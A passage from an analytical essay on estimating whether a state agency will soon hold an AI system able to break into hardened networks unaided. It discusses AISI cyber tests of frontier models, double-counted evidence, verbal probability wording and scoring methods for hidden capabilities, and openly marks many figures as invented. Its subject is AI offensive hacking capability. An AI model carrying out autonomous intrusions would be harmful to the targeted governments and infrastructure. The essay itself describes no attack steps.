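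The averages alone allow a total anywhere from 35% to 67%. The total is 35% if the weaker routes work only when the open-weight route does, and 67% if no two routes ever work at the same time. The table leaves out theft of a leading company's model, which would add to the total, perhaps by only a few percentage points because stolen models matter most when the other routes have failed.

### Adjusting for silence and past errors

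*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Geo News did report that by December AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though AI assistance is very different from an AI system working alone.

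A careful agency would use a new capability sparingly, so this near-silence is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that outsiders would have seen no clear sign by now in 90% of cases where the agency will hold the system by March, and in 97% of cases where it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.93, which lowers the estimate from 47% to 45%.

Past errors are a reason to move the forecast earlier. Estimators have often expected a rival's first success later than it came, and recent forecasts of AI hacking have also been too late. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling every 8 months. It cut this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected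 Zero Energy to stay unsolved "for a lot longer". Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

However, these surprises all involve AISI's work, so they may reflect one mistaken belief about the speed of progress. They also concern leading companies rather than state agencies, and forecasters have often raised false alarms about states' capabilities. A modest correction seems right. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.3, an invented figure, raises the estimate from 45% to 52%.

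The result depends most on the chance that other developers reach the level in time and on the correction for past errors. The table varies both, and again every number is invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Chance that other developers reach the level | Odds × 0.7 | Odds × 1.3 | Odds × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 37% | 52% | 62% |
| 75% | 55% | 70% | 78% |

A reasonable summary is 50%, with other defensible inputs giving 20% to 80%. That range isn't a confidence interval, and the forecast reaches either end only if both inputs are wrong in the same direction. By comparison, doubling the chances of a project run by the agency itself, from 8% to 16% and from 2% to 4%, adds less than two percentage points to the total. An extra week of analysis would be best spent studying how fast other developers are catching up.

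### Several reports of one observation

Six documents offer evidence about Zero Energy, but they all rest on the same few runs. AISI published a blog post and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Geo News carried an AFP story, Constantin wrote another, and Shanklin (2026) wrote *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC, the British government's cyber agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

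Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AI can break into hardened networks unaided, and gives the AISI result a likelihood ratio of 3 (both numbers are invented). The estimate rises to 43%. If the forecaster instead gives each of the six documents a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3^6, or 729, and the estimate rises to more than 99%. It's easy to make this mistake by reading the news for a week and feeling steadily more certain, though few people would make it if they wrote the calculation down.

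The remedy is to trace each document back to what someone observed and give each observation one likelihood ratio. Later reports still have some value, because a journalist may add a detail or catch an error, but they don't count as new tests.

Partly shared evidence is harder to combine. Irregular used different tasks from AISI but tested one of the same models. The forecaster should ask how much more likely Irregular's result is if the claim is true, *given that AISI's result is known*. A result that would deserve a ratio of 2 on its own might then deserve 1.5, which would raise the 43% to 53%. These ratios are invented too.

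Two judgments can also depend on each other even if neither source mentions it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking when it launched the model in mid-November, and AISI later said its test results supported the rating. But AISI had run its tests days before the launch, so OpenAI may have known the results when it chose the rating. An outsider who counts the rating and the test as separate confirmations may be counting the test twice.

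Official assessments have this problem in a form that outsiders can't fully resolve. The NCSC says that its assessment to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. If its conclusion is no stronger than the public evidence supports, a forecaster who has already used that evidence should barely change their forecast. If it goes much further, the difference may come from secret intelligence or from the agency's greater caution, and deserves a modest likelihood ratio of its own.

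### What rounding to words costs

Official estimates often express probability in words. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and "unlikely" that it will fundamentally change their goals. People can disagree widely about how likely such words mean something is, without noticing that they disagree. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement.

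In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 political questions between 2011 and 2015. They sorted each numerical forecast into a category, replaced it with the category's midpoint, and recalculated the Brier score. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the average score became. "Superforecasters" are people who finished in the top 2% in some year of the tournament.

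| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as in "we judge that" | 31% | 562% |
| Three, as in low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 2% | 40% |
| Seven on the official US scale of 2015 | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look so large partly because their original scores were very low. A forecast of 98% that comes true scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, over 150 times as much. Even the median loss with two categories was 142%. Using only two or three categories clearly discards useful information, but the official seven-step scale reduces ordinary forecasters' accuracy very little, provided that readers know which numbers the words stand for.

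It is less clear how far this applies to hidden capabilities. The forecasts were all about future events, and people made them an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues expect that judging present facts is easier, which would make precision at least as valuable there, but they had no data to test this. I doubt it is easier when somebody is hiding the facts. Forecasters who never learn the answers may be more like the tournament's untrained individuals, who lost 15% when their forecasts were rounded to two categories and almost nothing with seven. But teamwork and an hour of training each increased the number of categories people could use reliably, whereas education and numeracy made no clear difference.

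For the hacking agency, if the calculated 52% were right, reporting 50% instead would barely change the expected Brier score of 0.25. Writing "more likely than not", which a reader might take as 75%, would raise it to 0.30.

### Scoring before the files open

The most direct method is to seal the forecast and open it when the government declassifies the records. The forecaster can leave a copy with a third party so nobody can change it later. This method rewards accuracy about what the agency really had, but the forecaster may wait decades for a result, and the declassified files may be a biased sample.

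Consider an invented example with 100 such questions, where the true answer to half is yes. Governments release proof in 40% of the cases where the capability existed and 10% of those where it didn't, so the files settle 20 questions as yes and 5 as no. A forecaster who always said 50% is perfectly calibrated across all 100 questions but scores 0.25 on the 25 settled ones. Another who always said 80% scores 0.16 on the settled questions and looks perfectly calibrated, but would have scored 0.34 on all 100. With 75 answers missing, a fair report would give the second forecaster's overall score as between 0.07 and 0.52.

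Forecasters can get results sooner by predicting events that outsiders can see. In November 2026 the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. People can check the warning by the end of 2028 if someone defines "AI-powered" now.

The weak point is the link between the visible event and the hidden capability. A forecaster might predict whether, by the end of 2027, any government will publicly blame the agency for an intrusion that an AI system carried out alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 15% if the agency has the system and 3% if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the hidden claim a 90% chance should then give the visible event 13.8%, and one who gives the claim 10% should give the event 4.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.019 and 0.002. The difference is so small that it would take many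 such questions to show which forecaster understands the agency better. The method also rewards skill at predicting what governments and journalists will reveal, which is different from understanding the agency.

A *backtest* uses old cases whose answers are already public, so organisers can score forecasts the same day. Forecasters receive the evidence that analysts had at the time, such as the July 1948 file on the Soviet atomic bomb. This rewards good reasoning from incomplete evidence, but anyone who recognises the case knows that the bomb came in 1949, and an AI forecaster has almost certainly read about it. Organisers can remove names and dates. They should also include suspected programmes that didn't exist, because without them the best strategy may be to say that every rival is further ahead than it seems. Even a well-designed backtest can't show whether the same reasoning works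 on AI, because there are no declassified AI cases yet.

*Reciprocal scoring* doesn't require knowing the true answer. Each forecaster predicts the median estimate of a skilled group and scores well by coming close to it. If the group's members can't coordinate, their best strategy is often to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, so they have a reason to work hard even on questions that may never be resolved.

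Reciprocal scoring also rewards agreement when the group is wrong. A skilled panel in 1948 might well have given mid-1953 for the Soviet bomb. A forecaster who agreed would then have scored best, and one who correctly said 1949 would have scored worst. The method also discourages forecasters from using private evidence. Suppose the panel's median is 50% and one forecaster has seen a document that justifies 85%. Answering honestly brings a penalty of 0.35², or about 0.12, while hiding the evidence and answering 50% brings none. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits questions where everyone has the same public evidence, and is a bad way to get forecasts from someone who has seen a leaked document.

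For the question about the hacking agency, it makes sense to seal the 50% forecast, publish several forecasts of visible events alongside it, and write down how we assume they are linked. Backtests are most useful for choosing corrections such as the 1.3, which forecasters shouldn't choose by feel if they have a record to learn from. I would use reciprocal scoring only to keep a panel working carefully until the answer is known, and never as proof that the panel was right.

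### When to update

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the estimate, because it's tempting to explain an awkward one away after it has happened. For this forecast, the list might be:

- An open-weight model breaks into Zero Energy or a comparable network. The first column of the table of routes then applies, and the estimate before adjustments rises from 47% to at least 84%.
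- AISI publishes the tests it plans on other companies' models. A success by a company outside the leading group matters much more than another by OpenAI.
- AISI repeats the test without the setup error. If the success rate falls sharply, the question is about an easier task than it appears to be, and someone should write a second question for the harder one.
- The state gains a legal right to use its companies' models, or one of those companies delays a release because of hacking risks.
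- A leak, defector or court case produces evidence from inside an agency of this type.
- Investigators find a better way to recognise intrusions by AI systems. If they then find none, the silence becomes more informative.
- Mid-March arrives and no other developer has come close to the level. The estimate should then move towards the 11% in the second column.

An estimate can be wrong without being bad, but some faults are visible long before the answer is. These are good reasons to distrust one:

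- The total is lower than the chance of one of its routes, or higher than all of them added together.
- The probability of holding the capability is the same for March 2027 as for March 2029, with no explanation.
- The estimate doesn't fall when its main source turns out to be false.
- Both a detection and a lack of detections raise it.
- The author can't say which numbers came from measurements and which were guesses.
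- The range is so wide that no evidence could move it. The 20% to 80% range for the hacking agency is wide too, but a single open-weight release could rule out much of it.
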